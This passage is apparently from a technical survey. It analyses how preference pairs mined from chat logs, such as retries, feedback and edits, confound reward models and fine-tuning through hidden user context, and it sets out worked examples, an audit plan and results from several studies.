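If all three hold, the average logged verdict on a comparison equals the average verdict that the whole population of users would give.

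A mined pair comes closest to meeting the consistency condition. A vegan shown both recipes side by side, in reply to the bare request, would probably have chosen the same one. The condition fails if the user's need changed along the way, for instance if the user learned that a guest was vegan only after reading the first recipe. It also fails if the developer counts silence as acceptance, since the log may then contain a verdict the user never gave.

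A mined pair without its added context breaks the condition of no hidden confounding. Storing the context can repair this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar restate the condition to require only that the verdict be independent of the texts among users with the same context. The repair works to the extent that the stored context covers everything that mattered about the user's need. If a log records "vegan" but not "for a child who hates chickpeas", some confounding remains.

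Overlap fails in two ways, and storing the context fixes neither. First, people who are happy with cheese almost never ask for a vegan version, so the log contains almost none of their judgments of one. Second, among vegans who retried, the revised recipe nearly always meets the need and the original almost never does. The log therefore has few cases in which a vegan compares a clear vegan recipe with a muddled one, the comparison from which a model would learn to write well for vegans.

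Strict overlap is impossible for text because most responses appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore ask only that the features which influence users, such as accuracy or tone, appear in every combination. They simulated users who cared about truthfulness and following instructions, then raised the correlation between these two features in the training data from 0 to 0.9. Accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent on new examples with the same correlation, but from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent on examples where the two features favoured different responses.

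This problem can affect testing as well as training. In informed retries, the response that better meets the added need is almost always the revised one. Held-out retries from the same log share this pattern, so a reward model can score well on them and still fail on a matched pair. In a harsher test, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made the type of prompt perfectly predict what the user valued. On cases that broke this pattern, all three of their reward models were right slightly less than 55 per cent of the time, including one designed to resist such confounding.

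People who never react are also missing from the pairs. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as Y = Y* · T, where Y* is 1 if the user likes a response, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that, for example by copying the text, and Y is what the log records. Y = 0 can mean that the user disliked the response, or liked it and did nothing. The chance of acting also depends on the task, since people often copy a factual answer but rarely copy a remark from a casual chat. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who got a cheese recipe, only 49 retried. The other 951 contribute no pairs, though they include nearly everyone whose opinion would count against serving a vegan recipe by default.

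A hidden need does little harm if the model can infer it from the original prompt, because the average score and the score in context are then nearly the same. The experiments by Misra and colleagues are close to this case. Their simulated users edited emails and summaries according to preferences that the model never saw, but the preferences depended on the type of source article, which the model could infer from the text. Training on the edits with DPO reduced the editing that emails needed from about 0.5 to 0.34 of the response's length. The results for summaries were mixed, and in one of two settings DPO did worse than no training. The email result therefore applies to preferences that a model can infer from the prompt, not to one-off needs such as cooking for a vegan guest.

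### Averaging over hidden context

Suppose a developer does run the random experiment, and people who asked for pasta choose between the two recipes. The reward model still sees only the bare prompt, so it has to combine the verdicts of vegans and everyone else. The share who choose the vegan recipe is

0.2 × 0.953 + 0.8 × 0.047 ≈ 0.228

A reward model fitted to these choices gives the vegan recipe a score difference of ln(0.228 / 0.772) ≈ −1.22. The sign is right, but the average score was −1.8. The two differ because the model averages people's choices, which don't show how much each person cared.

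Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this kind of averaging in general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a verdict but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others. Their example is an assistant that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less.

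Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20 per cent of students who need it and annoys the others, which lowers their score by 1 point. Its average score is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the assistant should include it. But the share of students who would choose an answer that includes it is only 0.2 × σ(10) + 0.8 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.42. Preference training can therefore get the sign of the information's average value wrong, even when every user answers honestly and the developer samples users fairly.

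Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking still agrees with the average score if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every response, under a mild further condition. Ordinary differences in patience or mood might come close to meeting these conditions, but a dietary need doesn't, because it changes the scores of some recipes a lot and others hardly at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from comparisons alone, however many there are. A developer who needs that ranking has to collect other data, such as ratings of how much a response helped, or the context itself.

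The Borda result assumes that users compare randomly chosen pairs. Mined pairs aren't random, because which answers get compared depends on what the user needs. With random pairs, the vegan recipe would get −1.22 instead of −1.8, but with informed retries it gets +3.

### A worked example with 1,000 retries

Suppose 850 of 1,000 retries are informed and 150 are plain, roughly the proportions Jin and colleagues found for retries with and without feedback. In every retry, one of the two responses is better written, which earns it 1 point more than the other. The revised response is the better-written one half the time, so the average redraw effect is zero. In informed retries, the revised response also gains 3 points for meeting the user's need. The user may keep either version, and the log records which one.

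| Retry | Better-written response | Pairs | Lead of the revised response | Chance that the user keeps the revised response | Pairs won by the better-written response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Revised | 425 | 3 + 1 = 4 | σ(4) = 98.2% | 417.4 |
| Informed | Original | 425 | 3 − 1 = 2 | σ(2) = 88.1% | 50.7 |
| Plain | Revised | 75 | 1 | σ(1) = 73.1% | 54.8 |
| Plain | Original | 75 | −1 | σ(−1) = 26.9% | 54.8 |

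Now fit a reward model that can detect only writing quality. It gives the better-written response a lead of w in every pair and so a σ(w) chance of winning. The best fit sets that chance equal to the share of pairs that the better-written response actually won:

(417.4 + 50.7 + 54.8 + 54.8) / 1,000 ≈ 0.578

w = ln(0.578 / 0.422) ≈ 0.31

The true weight on writing quality is 1. Fitting the plain retries alone would have given this weight, since the better-written response wins 73.1 per cent of them and ln(0.731 / 0.269) = 1. In the informed retries, the match with the user's need usually decides the outcome, so including them makes writing quality seem to matter less than it does.

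In this example, the weight shrinks even though quality is unrelated to which response meets the need. This happens because logistic models are noncollapsible, which means that leaving out a variable that affects the outcome pulls the other variables' weights towards zero, even if it is unrelated to those variables. In a worked example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), this effect reduces a true weight of 1 to 0.79. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that noncollapsibility can pull an estimate towards zero but never past it, whereas confounding can reverse its sign.

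A small change to the example produces such a reversal. Suppose that a model with extra requirements to meet tends to write less clearly, so that the revised response is the better-written one in only 30 per cent of informed retries. The better-written response then wins

850 × (0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.119) + 150 × 0.731 ≈ 431

of the 1,000 pairs, and the weight becomes ln(0.431 / 0.569) ≈ −0.28. The reward model has now learned to prefer worse writing.

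The example also understates the distortion in most mined datasets, which contain only pairs in which the user accepted the revision. If the developer dropped the other pairs from the original example, about 867 would remain. The better-written response would win 472 of them, and the weight would fall from 0.31 to 0.18.

A more capable reward model can also detect specific details, such as whether a recipe is vegan. Let v be the credit it gives for the detail that each informed revision includes and each original lacks. The informed rows of the table then give two equations:

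v + w = ln(0.982 / 0.018) ≈ 4

v − w = ln(0.881 / 0.119) ≈ 2

The solution is v = 3 and w = 1. The weight on quality is now correct, and the model predicts new retries from the same log as well as possible. But because its input doesn't include the added context, it gives a vegan recipe the 3 points for every user. If the detail suits 20 per cent of the people who send the prompt and is worth −3 points to the rest, its average value is the −1.8 calculated earlier.

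The gap between 3 and −1.8 comes entirely from a wrong assumption about who is asking. Pitis and colleagues prove that the error in an average score is at most the sum of two parts, one from misjudging responses for people in a given context and one from misjudging how common each context is. Suppose the reward model scores the recipe correctly for both groups but treats everyone as vegan. The first part is then zero, so scoring individual recipes better wouldn't reduce the gap. The second part is 3 × |0.2 − 1| + 3 × |0.8 − 0| = 4.8, which is the whole gap.

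For a bare pasta request, this reward model predicts that 95 per cent of users will choose the vegan recipe, but only 23 per cent would. It would also rank a vegan recipe above a cheese one that was 2 points better written, since 3 − 2 = 1. The calculation of v does not use the share of vegans among all the people asking. If vegans were 2 per cent of them instead of 20, the reward model would still give the detail 3 points, although the detail's average value would be −2.88.

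Some logs also contain evidence against vegan recipes, because when an original response is vegan, users who want cheese ask for it. An assistant whose first recipe nearly always includes cheese produces very few of these retries. They would become common only after a retrained assistant had begun giving vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

Real users add many different details, and few will appear as often as veganism does here. A reward model can still learn what the revisions have in common, such as naming a diet, a deadline or an audience that the original prompt never mentioned. Training an assistant to raise the reward model's score would encourage it to invent such details, because responses that contained them were usually preferred in the logs.

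## Measuring how much of a preference comes from added information

A developer can estimate how much a mined pair depends on its added context without generating new answers. A judge, either a reward model or a language model, scores both responses twice, once with the added context visible and once with it hidden. In the pasta case, the judge first compares the two recipes as replies to someone who needs a vegan dish, then as replies to the request alone. If the chickpea recipe wins the first comparison and loses the second, its advantage depends on the diet.

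Over many pairs, the developer compares how often the revised response wins in each condition.

| Win rate with context visible | Win rate with context hidden | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The revised response is better for most people who send this prompt |
| High | Low | Its advantage depends on the added context |
| About half | Low | The context matters, but the revised response often fails to meet the need |
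| Low | High | It answers the original prompt better but ignores what the user added |
| Low | Low | It is worse either way, so the user may not really have accepted it |
| About half | About half | The responses are equally good, or the judge can't tell them apart |

A high win rate in both conditions doesn't rule out added information. In the earlier sorting-function example, a good judge would prefer the repaired code even without seeing the user's bug report.

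Win rates count a narrow win and a wide one alike, so a judge that produces scores gives the developer more to work with. If J is the judge's score, then for each pair

context gap = [J(x, c, y1) − J(x, c, y0)] − [J(x, y1) − J(x, y0)]

In the earlier example, 20 per cent of the people asking are vegan and the two recipes are equally well written. With a perfect judge, the chickpea recipe leads by 3 points when the diet is visible and trails by 1.8 when it is hidden, so the context gap is 4.8, but the information effect is only 3. The other 1.8 points arise because a vegan recipe suits most of the people asking less well, which makes the lead negative instead of zero when the diet is hidden. The context gap therefore measures the error a developer makes by treating one vegan's preference as everyone's. It equals the information effect only if the added detail makes no difference on average.

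### The test on real conversations

Liu and colleagues ran this test on WildChat and on LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS), which comes from a site where people try out and compare models. From each collection they took 1,000 exchanges in which their classifier had marked the user's next message as negative feedback. A reward model built on Llama 3 scored each answer with both user messages in the prompt, then with only the first.

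GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the logs, also wrote two new answers. It wrote one from the original prompt alone and the other by rewriting the original response using the feedback. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named answer won.

| Comparison | LMSYS, feedback visible | LMSYS, hidden | WildChat, feedback visible | WildChat, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
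| Logged follow-up against original response | 58 | 25 | 74 | 29 |
| Feedback-based rewrite against from-scratch answer | 48 | 19 | 44 | 9 |
| From-scratch answer against original response | 81 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Feedback-based rewrite against logged follow-up | 81 | 81 | 70 | 71 |

The bottom half of the table works as a control. When neither answer used the feedback, or both did, adding it to the reward model's prompt changed the win rate by at most 5 points. When only one answer used it, the win rate changed by 29 to 45 points. A longer prompt alone therefore can't explain the large shifts.

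To put the first LMSYS result on the scale of reward scores, convert both win rates to log-odds:

ln(0.58 / 0.42) − ln(0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 0.32 + 1.10 = 1.42

The same calculation for WildChat gives about 1.94. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error is modest, so the LMSYS figure of 1.42 would probably stay between 1.2 and 1.6 if the experiment were repeated. But 1.42 would be only a rough estimate of the information effect even if that effect and the context gap were the same.

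The conversion assumes every pair has the same chance of a win. But the reward model gives each answer a fixed score, and the win rate measures only how often one score was higher. A log-odds gap of 1.42 could therefore come from moderate shifts in every pair or from very large shifts in a third of them.

The classifier is a bigger worry, because most of its "negative feedback" labels were wrong when checked on fully labelled conversations. Some of the mislabelled messages were probably new requests. The follow-up response would then answer a different question from the original response, so it would naturally lose when the reward model was given only the first question, and this would inflate the gap.

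The visible condition is also imperfect, because the prompt included both user messages but not the answer between them. A remark such as "The second one is not working" means little without the list it refers to. The exchanges also include follow-ups that the user disliked, whereas a mined dataset keeps only those the user accepted, so the 58 per cent is not an estimate of how often users prefer the revised response in mined pairs.

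### Is the feedback weak, or is the judge uninformed?

Liu and colleagues concluded that feedback is a noisy signal because rewrites that used it did no better than fresh answers from the same model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful but the evaluation fails to show it. After filtering out feedback that wouldn't apply to other users, they had Gemini-3-Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B revise 1,000 responses from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Gemini-3.1-Pro was then shown the feedback and judged whether each revision addressed it.

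The larger model resolved the issue in 70 per cent of cases without the feedback and 89 per cent with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26 to 53 per cent. But when Gemini-3.1-Pro compared the larger model's two revisions without seeing the feedback, it preferred the one written without feedback in 55 per cent of cases and the one written with it in 32 per cent. The rest were ties.

A judge can reasonably prefer an uninformed revision if it also fixed the problem, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which only the informed revision fixed it. In those cases, the judge chose the informed revision 34 per cent of the time for the larger model (215 cases) and 54 per cent of the time for the smaller (274 cases).

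These cases depend on automatic verdicts about which revision fixed the problem, and on real conversations those verdicts agreed poorly with human annotation, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24 from 63 usable cases. Some of the 215 cases must therefore be mislabelled. If half were, and the judge chose the informed revision in those at its overall rate of 32 per cent, it would have chosen it in about 36 per cent of the correctly labelled cases, which is hardly a change. Even if the judge had rejected the informed revision in every mislabelled case, it would have chosen it in 68 per cent of the correctly labelled ones, and so still been wrong in about a third of them.

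In a second experiment with cleaner labels, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential step. Agreement with human annotation rose to 0.81. When only the informed revision had repaired the error, the judge chose it in 55 per cent of cases for the larger model and 81 per cent for the smaller. The judge's weakness is less severe when the labels are reliable, but it persists.

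So the feedback is useful for fixing what the user complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the poor showing of feedback-based answers in Liu and colleagues' study to the evaluation. This could explain why the rewrite won only 19 per cent of comparisons with the feedback hidden. It is a poor explanation for the 48 per cent, because the reward model was given the feedback in those comparisons.

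Three other explanations fit the 48 per cent better:

- **An unequal start.** The rewrite began from a weaker model's answer, while the competing answer began from a blank page. The rewrite may have kept flaws that a fresh attempt would have avoided. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this by starting both revisions from the same answer.
- **Bad feedback.** Liu and colleagues didn't filter out mistaken complaints, personal remarks or new requests that the classifier had mislabelled.
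- **Poor use of context.** Pitis and colleagues tested judges on pairs in which the context alone determines the right answer. Two reward models of 7 and 13 billion parameters chose correctly about 87 per cent of the time when the context stated what to look for, but only 75 to 77 per cent when it described the user's situation and left them to work out what mattered.

The two studies also measured different things. An answer can fix the fault the user named and still be worse overall, for instance by losing a useful explanation. An experiment to separate the two readings would use two revisions of the same draft, one written with the feedback and one without. The same judge would compare them with the feedback visible and then hidden. If the revision written with the feedback wins only when the feedback is visible, it lost the other comparison because the judge lacked that information. If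 it loses both times, either using the feedback made the answer worse or the judge ignored the feedback.

### What a judge misses when context is hidden

A judge can miss an improvement because it lacks a fact or because it fails to notice an error. A better judge helps only with the second problem, because no judge could tell from a pasta request alone that the user is vegan.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a clear example of a judge lacking a relevant fact. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant with three retrieved passages replied that the passages did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in three runs. When shown the passages, the judge noticed that one gave a price range per square foot.

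The researchers then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge catches and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, on a benchmark of claims checked against source texts. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where guessing would score 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. These tests concern factual support, not users' tastes, but a hidden dietary need is an even clearer case of a judge lacking information it needs.

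A careful enough reader could have found most of the planted errors in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, and the judge's ability did matter there. When Gemini-3-Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, its accuracy was 87.7 per cent on questions where it could fix the error without the feedback and 72.2 per cent where it needed the feedback. A model that can't find an error when revising an answer is also more likely to miss that error when judging one. Using the same model to generate and judge answers is therefore a poor check on what the feedback contributed.

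Judges who lack a substantive reason to choose an answer rely on style instead. Malaviya and colleagues found that adding context reduced the share of judgements justified by matters such as tone, length and formatting by 5 to 7 percentage points. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes and fewer substantive corrections, which may be why a judge without the feedback liked them. A judge may also know little about what people want. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), two language models given no training examples predicted people's choices between two answers with only 53 and 55 per cent accuracy on 695 pairs.

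Showing the judge the context can introduce another bias. *WildFeedback* ran a similar comparison on 500 of its pairs, using GPT-4 as the judge with and without a summary of the user's preferences as a checklist. It reports that GPT-4 chose the answers meant to satisfy the user more often when it had the checklist. But the model that wrote those answers had used the same summary, so a judge that checks answers against the summary will tend to favour them, even if the summary is wrong about what the user wanted.

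Showing a judge the user's raw complaint adds another problem, because the complaint reveals which answer the user disliked. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that model judges rated the same answers differently after seeing their peers' opinions. A judge who reads "This is useless, I'm vegan" might mark down the pecorino recipe partly because the user sounds angry, as well as because the cheese isn't vegan. The neutral statement "The dish must be vegan" gives the judge the relevant fact without revealing the user's verdict.

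### Judges that underrate and reward models that overrate

A low score with the context hidden can be correct, as the pasta example shows. The judge underrates an informed answer when it rates the original higher despite a change that everyone would want, as with the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted.

A reward model trained on mined pairs can err in the opposite direction. In the worked example, the model gave every vegan recipe 3 extra points. It may do this whatever the prompt says about diet, because no prompt in its training data mentioned diet.

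| What the prompt says about diet | Correct lead of the vegan recipe | Lead given by a reward model that ignores the diet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.8 | 3 |
| The user is vegan | 3 | 3 |
| The user wants cheese | −3 | 3 |

This reward model would have a context gap of 3 − 3 = 0, which suggests there is no problem, but the correct gap is 4.8. A developer who tests mined pairs with a reward model trained on those same pairs may therefore find nothing wrong, because the model has learned the distortion. The initial test should use a judge that wasn't trained on the mined pairs.

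The evidence for this kind of overrating is less direct than the evidence for underrating. Unjustified complaints about refusals distorted a reward model that Peng and colleagues trained. But their larger reward model, trained on users' reactions, scored 69.7 per cent on a test designed to catch models that favour superficial style, compared with 62.8 per cent for the best of eight conventional reward models. Logged feedback can make a reward model better at recognising substance, but that test doesn't measure whether the model assumes needs that the prompt never mentioned.

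The developer can use the same test to check whether a correction worked. They set aside mined pairs from users with no data in the training set, and score those pairs with the reward model before and after the correction. In the pasta example, the predicted share of people who would choose the vegan recipe after a bare request should fall from 95 per cent towards the true 23, while the prediction for users who say they are vegan should stay near 95. If both predictions fall, the model has probably learned to score vegan recipes lower in general.

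The developer should also try the opposite context, such as a user who wants cheese, because a model that rewards any mention of a diet would pass the other two checks. Accuracy on matched pairs also matters, because a correction that removes the bias towards added details may not be worthwhile if it makes the model worse at telling a clear recipe from a muddled one.

### An audit plan

The following plan suits a dataset that a developer has already sorted by event type.

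1. **Draw the sample.** Take 400 random pairs from each of five groups: plain retries, informed retries with facts about the user, informed retries with corrections that everyone would want, complaints without a correction, and manual edits. If the context changes the verdict in 40 per cent of a group's pairs, 400 pairs put a margin of about 6 percentage points on the difference between the two win rates, at 95 per cent confidence. With 100 pairs the margin is about 12 points. The general formula is 1.96 × √(f / n), where f is the share of verdicts that change and n is the number of pairs.

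2. **Write out the context.** Give the judge a short list of neutral facts taken from the user's message or edit. A short list should be enough: in Kumar and colleagues' tests, the most relevant 11 per cent of a source preserved 98 per cent of the errors that judges found with all of it. For manual edits, the developer shouldn't show the judge the user's final text as a model answer. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct reference summary beside a news article, it removed 82 per cent of the precision that the article had added.

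3. **Check that the judge uses context.** Before trusting a small gap, test the judge on pairs whose correct order reverses with the context. Pitis and colleagues' judges scored about 50 per cent on such pairs without context, as they should, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 90 per cent when the context stated what to look for. Some judges barely respond to instructions at all. Told to give bad answers the higher ratings, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still agreed with the usual ranking 87 per cent of the time on one benchmark.

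4. **Add irrelevant context.** Run a third condition in which each pair gets the facts from another user's case. Plain retries, which have no added context, need this condition most. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), irrelevant context left most judges' performance almost unchanged. But Kumar and colleagues found that a plausible wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, so the substitute facts should look believable. Any shift they cause shows how much of the gap could come from the extra text alone.

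5. **Run the judge.** Use a model that wrote neither response and wasn't trained on the mined pairs. If it compares responses side by side, show each pair in both orders. Three conditions, two orders and 2,000 pairs make 12,000 judgements.

6. **Have people check a sample.** Take 100 pairs from each group and assign three people to each condition, so that nobody sees the same pair with and without the context. That is 3,000 judgements for the visible and hidden conditions, close to the 2,700 that Malaviya and colleagues collected. Ask first whether each response meets each listed fact, then which response is better, and allow "can't tell". Long technical answers need specialists: Don-Yehiya and colleagues abandoned human side-by-side comparisons because annotators couldn't track the details. Perfect agreement is not a realistic target, since in *WildFeedback* people agreed with each other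 only 63 per cent of the time and with GPT-4 57 per cent, even with the checklist.

7. **Report each group separately.** Suppose the context shifts the win rate by 40 points in informed retries and not at all in plain ones. In a dataset with 85 per cent informed retries, the overall shift would be 34 points, which would wrongly cast doubt on the plain retries too. Complaints without a correction deserve their own figure because even a bare "wrong" carries information. In the planted-error experiment, it raised the smaller model's repair rate by about 10 points, compared with 17 for naming the problem and 32 for explaining the fix.

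## Training a model on answers that used hidden context

Added context also causes problems when a developer doesn't compare responses. The simplest way to use a revised response is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the revised response when given the original prompt. Tencent's *Echo* team trained its code-completion model in much this way. In the pasta case, the model would learn to answer a request for pasta with the chickpea dish, although the request doesn't mention a diet.

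### The best that such a model can do

Suppose that a share P(c | x) of the people who send prompt x have context c, and that a writer who knows the context produces answer y with probability q(y | x, c). The model receives only x, and gives the answer probability p(y | x). Fine-tuning minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over users and answers:

loss = −Σ P(c | x) q(y | x, c) log p(y | x), summed over every context c and answer y

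Since p doesn't depend on c, the contexts can be summed first. Let q̄(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) q(y | x, c), the average of the informed answers over the possible contexts. Then

loss = −Σ q̄(y | x) log p(y | x) = H(q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

Here H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training can change only the second term, so the best possible model has p = q̄. The loss that remains also has two parts:

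H(q̄) = Σ P(c | x) H(q(· | x, c)) + I(y; c | x)

The first part is the unpredictability that would remain even if the model knew the context, such as the choice between two equally good phrasings. The second part is the mutual information between answer and context given the prompt, which is how much the answer reveals about the user beyond what the prompt does. A larger model or a longer log can't remove this second part. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the same result for a loss that compares two distributions directly, where only the mutual information remains.

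Suppose 20 per cent of the people asking are vegan, and the informed writer has one recipe for vegans and one with cheese for everyone else. The best model offers the vegan recipe 20 per cent of the time. Its remaining loss is −(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8) ≈ 0.50, all of it mutual information.

That model has the lowest possible loss but isn't the most useful one. It picks a recipe without information about the user, so it suits them 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 per cent of the time, whereas an assistant that always offered cheese would do so 80 per cent of the time. Choosing the most probable answer instead of a random one would solve this, provided the training data had the right share of vegans.

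Mined data usually don't preserve the proportions of different users. Suppose 100 people ask for pasta and 20 of them are vegan. If 60 per cent of vegans and 2 per cent of other users ask for a change, as in the earlier example, vegans produce 12 retries and everyone else produces 1.6. Vegans then make up 88 per cent of the data. If each retry ended in a recipe that suited the user, the model that best fits the data would offer a vegan recipe 88 per cent of the time, and always choosing the most probable answer would raise that to 100 per cent.

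The average also contains no questions, because a writer who knows the user's diet has no reason to ask about it. A model trained on that writer's answers learns not to ask, even though asking was worth 0.6 points per user in the earlier calculation.

Averaging is harmless when the prompt determines the context, when everyone who sends the prompt has the same context, or when the context makes no difference to the answer. In the sorting-function example, the informed answers agree, so the model can learn them in full.

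When the model lacks context that the user had, it has to guess, and any facts it guesses are made up. A model trained on many emails like the one in Kikuta's example, without facts such as the regular Monday meeting, learns that a good email names an occasion. Because it writes one word at a time, it can write "during our regular", pick a weekday and continue fluently, so the result won't look like a blurred average. Most of the words in the training email teach the model something sound. The mutual information between the email and the hidden context is concentrated in the few words that depended on what the user knew.

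### When feedback-based rewrites made a model worse

Liu and colleagues tested this kind of training directly. They fine-tuned two open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the two kinds of GPT-4o-mini answer from their earlier comparison, those written from scratch and those rewritten using the user's feedback. Each experiment used 20,000 conversations, and the models had to produce the answers without seeing the feedback.

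GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, a harder set of real user requests. The two benchmarks use different scales.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, feedback-based | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, feedback-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
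| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the feedback-based answers gave higher MT-Bench scores in three of the four cases and lower WildBench scores in all four. The 20-point fall for Mistral on WildChat is far larger than the roughly one-point variation between training runs. Mistral still scored far above its untrained WildBench score of −19.01, because both sets of answers came from a stronger model. Vicuna trained on the feedback-based answers scored below its untrained score of 26.0.

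Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Data aimed at a model's failures may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. Alternatively, WildBench requests may already be clear and complete, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. WildBench prompts average 499 tokens and MT-Bench prompts 92. The averaging result favours the second explanation. A guess about an unstated need can help when the prompt gives little detail, but is more likely to contradict a detailed prompt.

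The experiment can't confirm this, because two problems from the earlier comparison affect only the rewrites. They started from a weaker model's draft, and some of the supposed complaints were new requests. A rewrite based on a new request could answer a question that isn't in the training prompt.

A better test would train one model on each of four kinds of answers: written from scratch or revised from the old draft, each with or without the feedback. If the draft caused the damage, both models trained on revised drafts would do badly. If hidden context caused it, both models trained on answers written with the feedback would do badly.

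### When feedback-based rewrites helped

Jin and colleagues reached a more favourable result with reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), the method described earlier. RLHI uses DPO to train a model to prefer feedback-based rewrites to the original responses, with the user's persona in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated both responses, so neither came from a more capable model.

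That required replacing ChatGPT's responses in the logs with new ones from Llama, while keeping the users' messages. A user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer may therefore refer to a fault that Llama's answer doesn't have.

The most useful comparison is with a model trained the same way on rewrites made without the original response or the feedback. The first three rows below show each model's win rate (%) against ChatGPT in conversations from 100 users, as judged by OpenAI's o3 model. The last two rows come from standard instruction-following tests with no user history.

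| Measure | Untrained | Rewrites from scratch | Rewrites using feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall user preference, no persona | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Personalisation, no persona | 38.2 | 52.5 | 54.6 |
| Personalisation, persona in the prompt | 39.8 | 54.6 | 62.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement didn't need the feedback. Training on rewrites from scratch produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained in overall preference, and 13.8 of the 14.3 gained on AlpacaEval. In the personalisation rows, the feedback added 2.1 points when the model had no persona at test time and 7.9 when it had one. This suggests that a model can learn from feedback what kind of answer each kind of user wants, but can apply this only if the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking.

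Jin and colleagues also discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. Without this filtering, the gain on their user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The reward model scored responses using the conversation and the persona, apparently without the later feedback, so the filter would tend to reject the chickpea recipe unless the persona mentioned a vegan diet. Some of the benefit may have come from removing pairs that depended on hidden context, whereas Liu and colleagues kept such pairs.

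The training method may also explain part of the difference. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, DPO did better than fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. They attribute this to the rejected responses, which show the model what to avoid.

A separate experiment used simulated feedback on mathematics. The simulated user said only where a solution went wrong, for example that step 3 seemed to contain an error, and the model revised it. Training on 10,000 such cases raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, including on science questions unlike the training problems. The feedback contained no personal information, and a careful solver could have found the error from the problem alone, so the model could learn to produce the corrected solution without help. But the reported results don't include training on solutions rewritten from scratch, so they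 don't show how much the feedback contributed.

### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid rewriting altogether. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), keeps the logged response and measures how the user's next message changes the probability of each token in it. If o is that message and y_<i stands for the tokens before token y_i, the training signal is

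A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Both probabilities come from the model in training, π. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Suppose an email opens with "Hey" and the user then asks for a formal tone. If the probability of "Hey" is 0.30 without that request and 0.03 with it, the signal is ln(0.03 / 0.30) ≈ −2.3, so training makes "Hey" less likely.

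Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 50,000 exchanges from *WildFeedback*. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five of their main tests. For example, its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. The researchers think smaller models may interpret the follow-up messages less reliably. The larger model's score on the hard prompts also fell, from 14.0 to 13.4, when it trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of ones selected for feedback.

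The method produces little signal when a user changes the subject. In one example, a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", and the signal stayed near zero throughout the email. New requests that a classifier mistakes for complaints should therefore do less damage with this method than in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

The method still responds to personal needs. A remark about a vegan diet would strongly lower the probability of "pecorino", and the update would apply to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers give the example of a user who asks for a more formal email, after which the model should write work emails more formally. That is good for the user who asked, but not necessarily for others who share the model.

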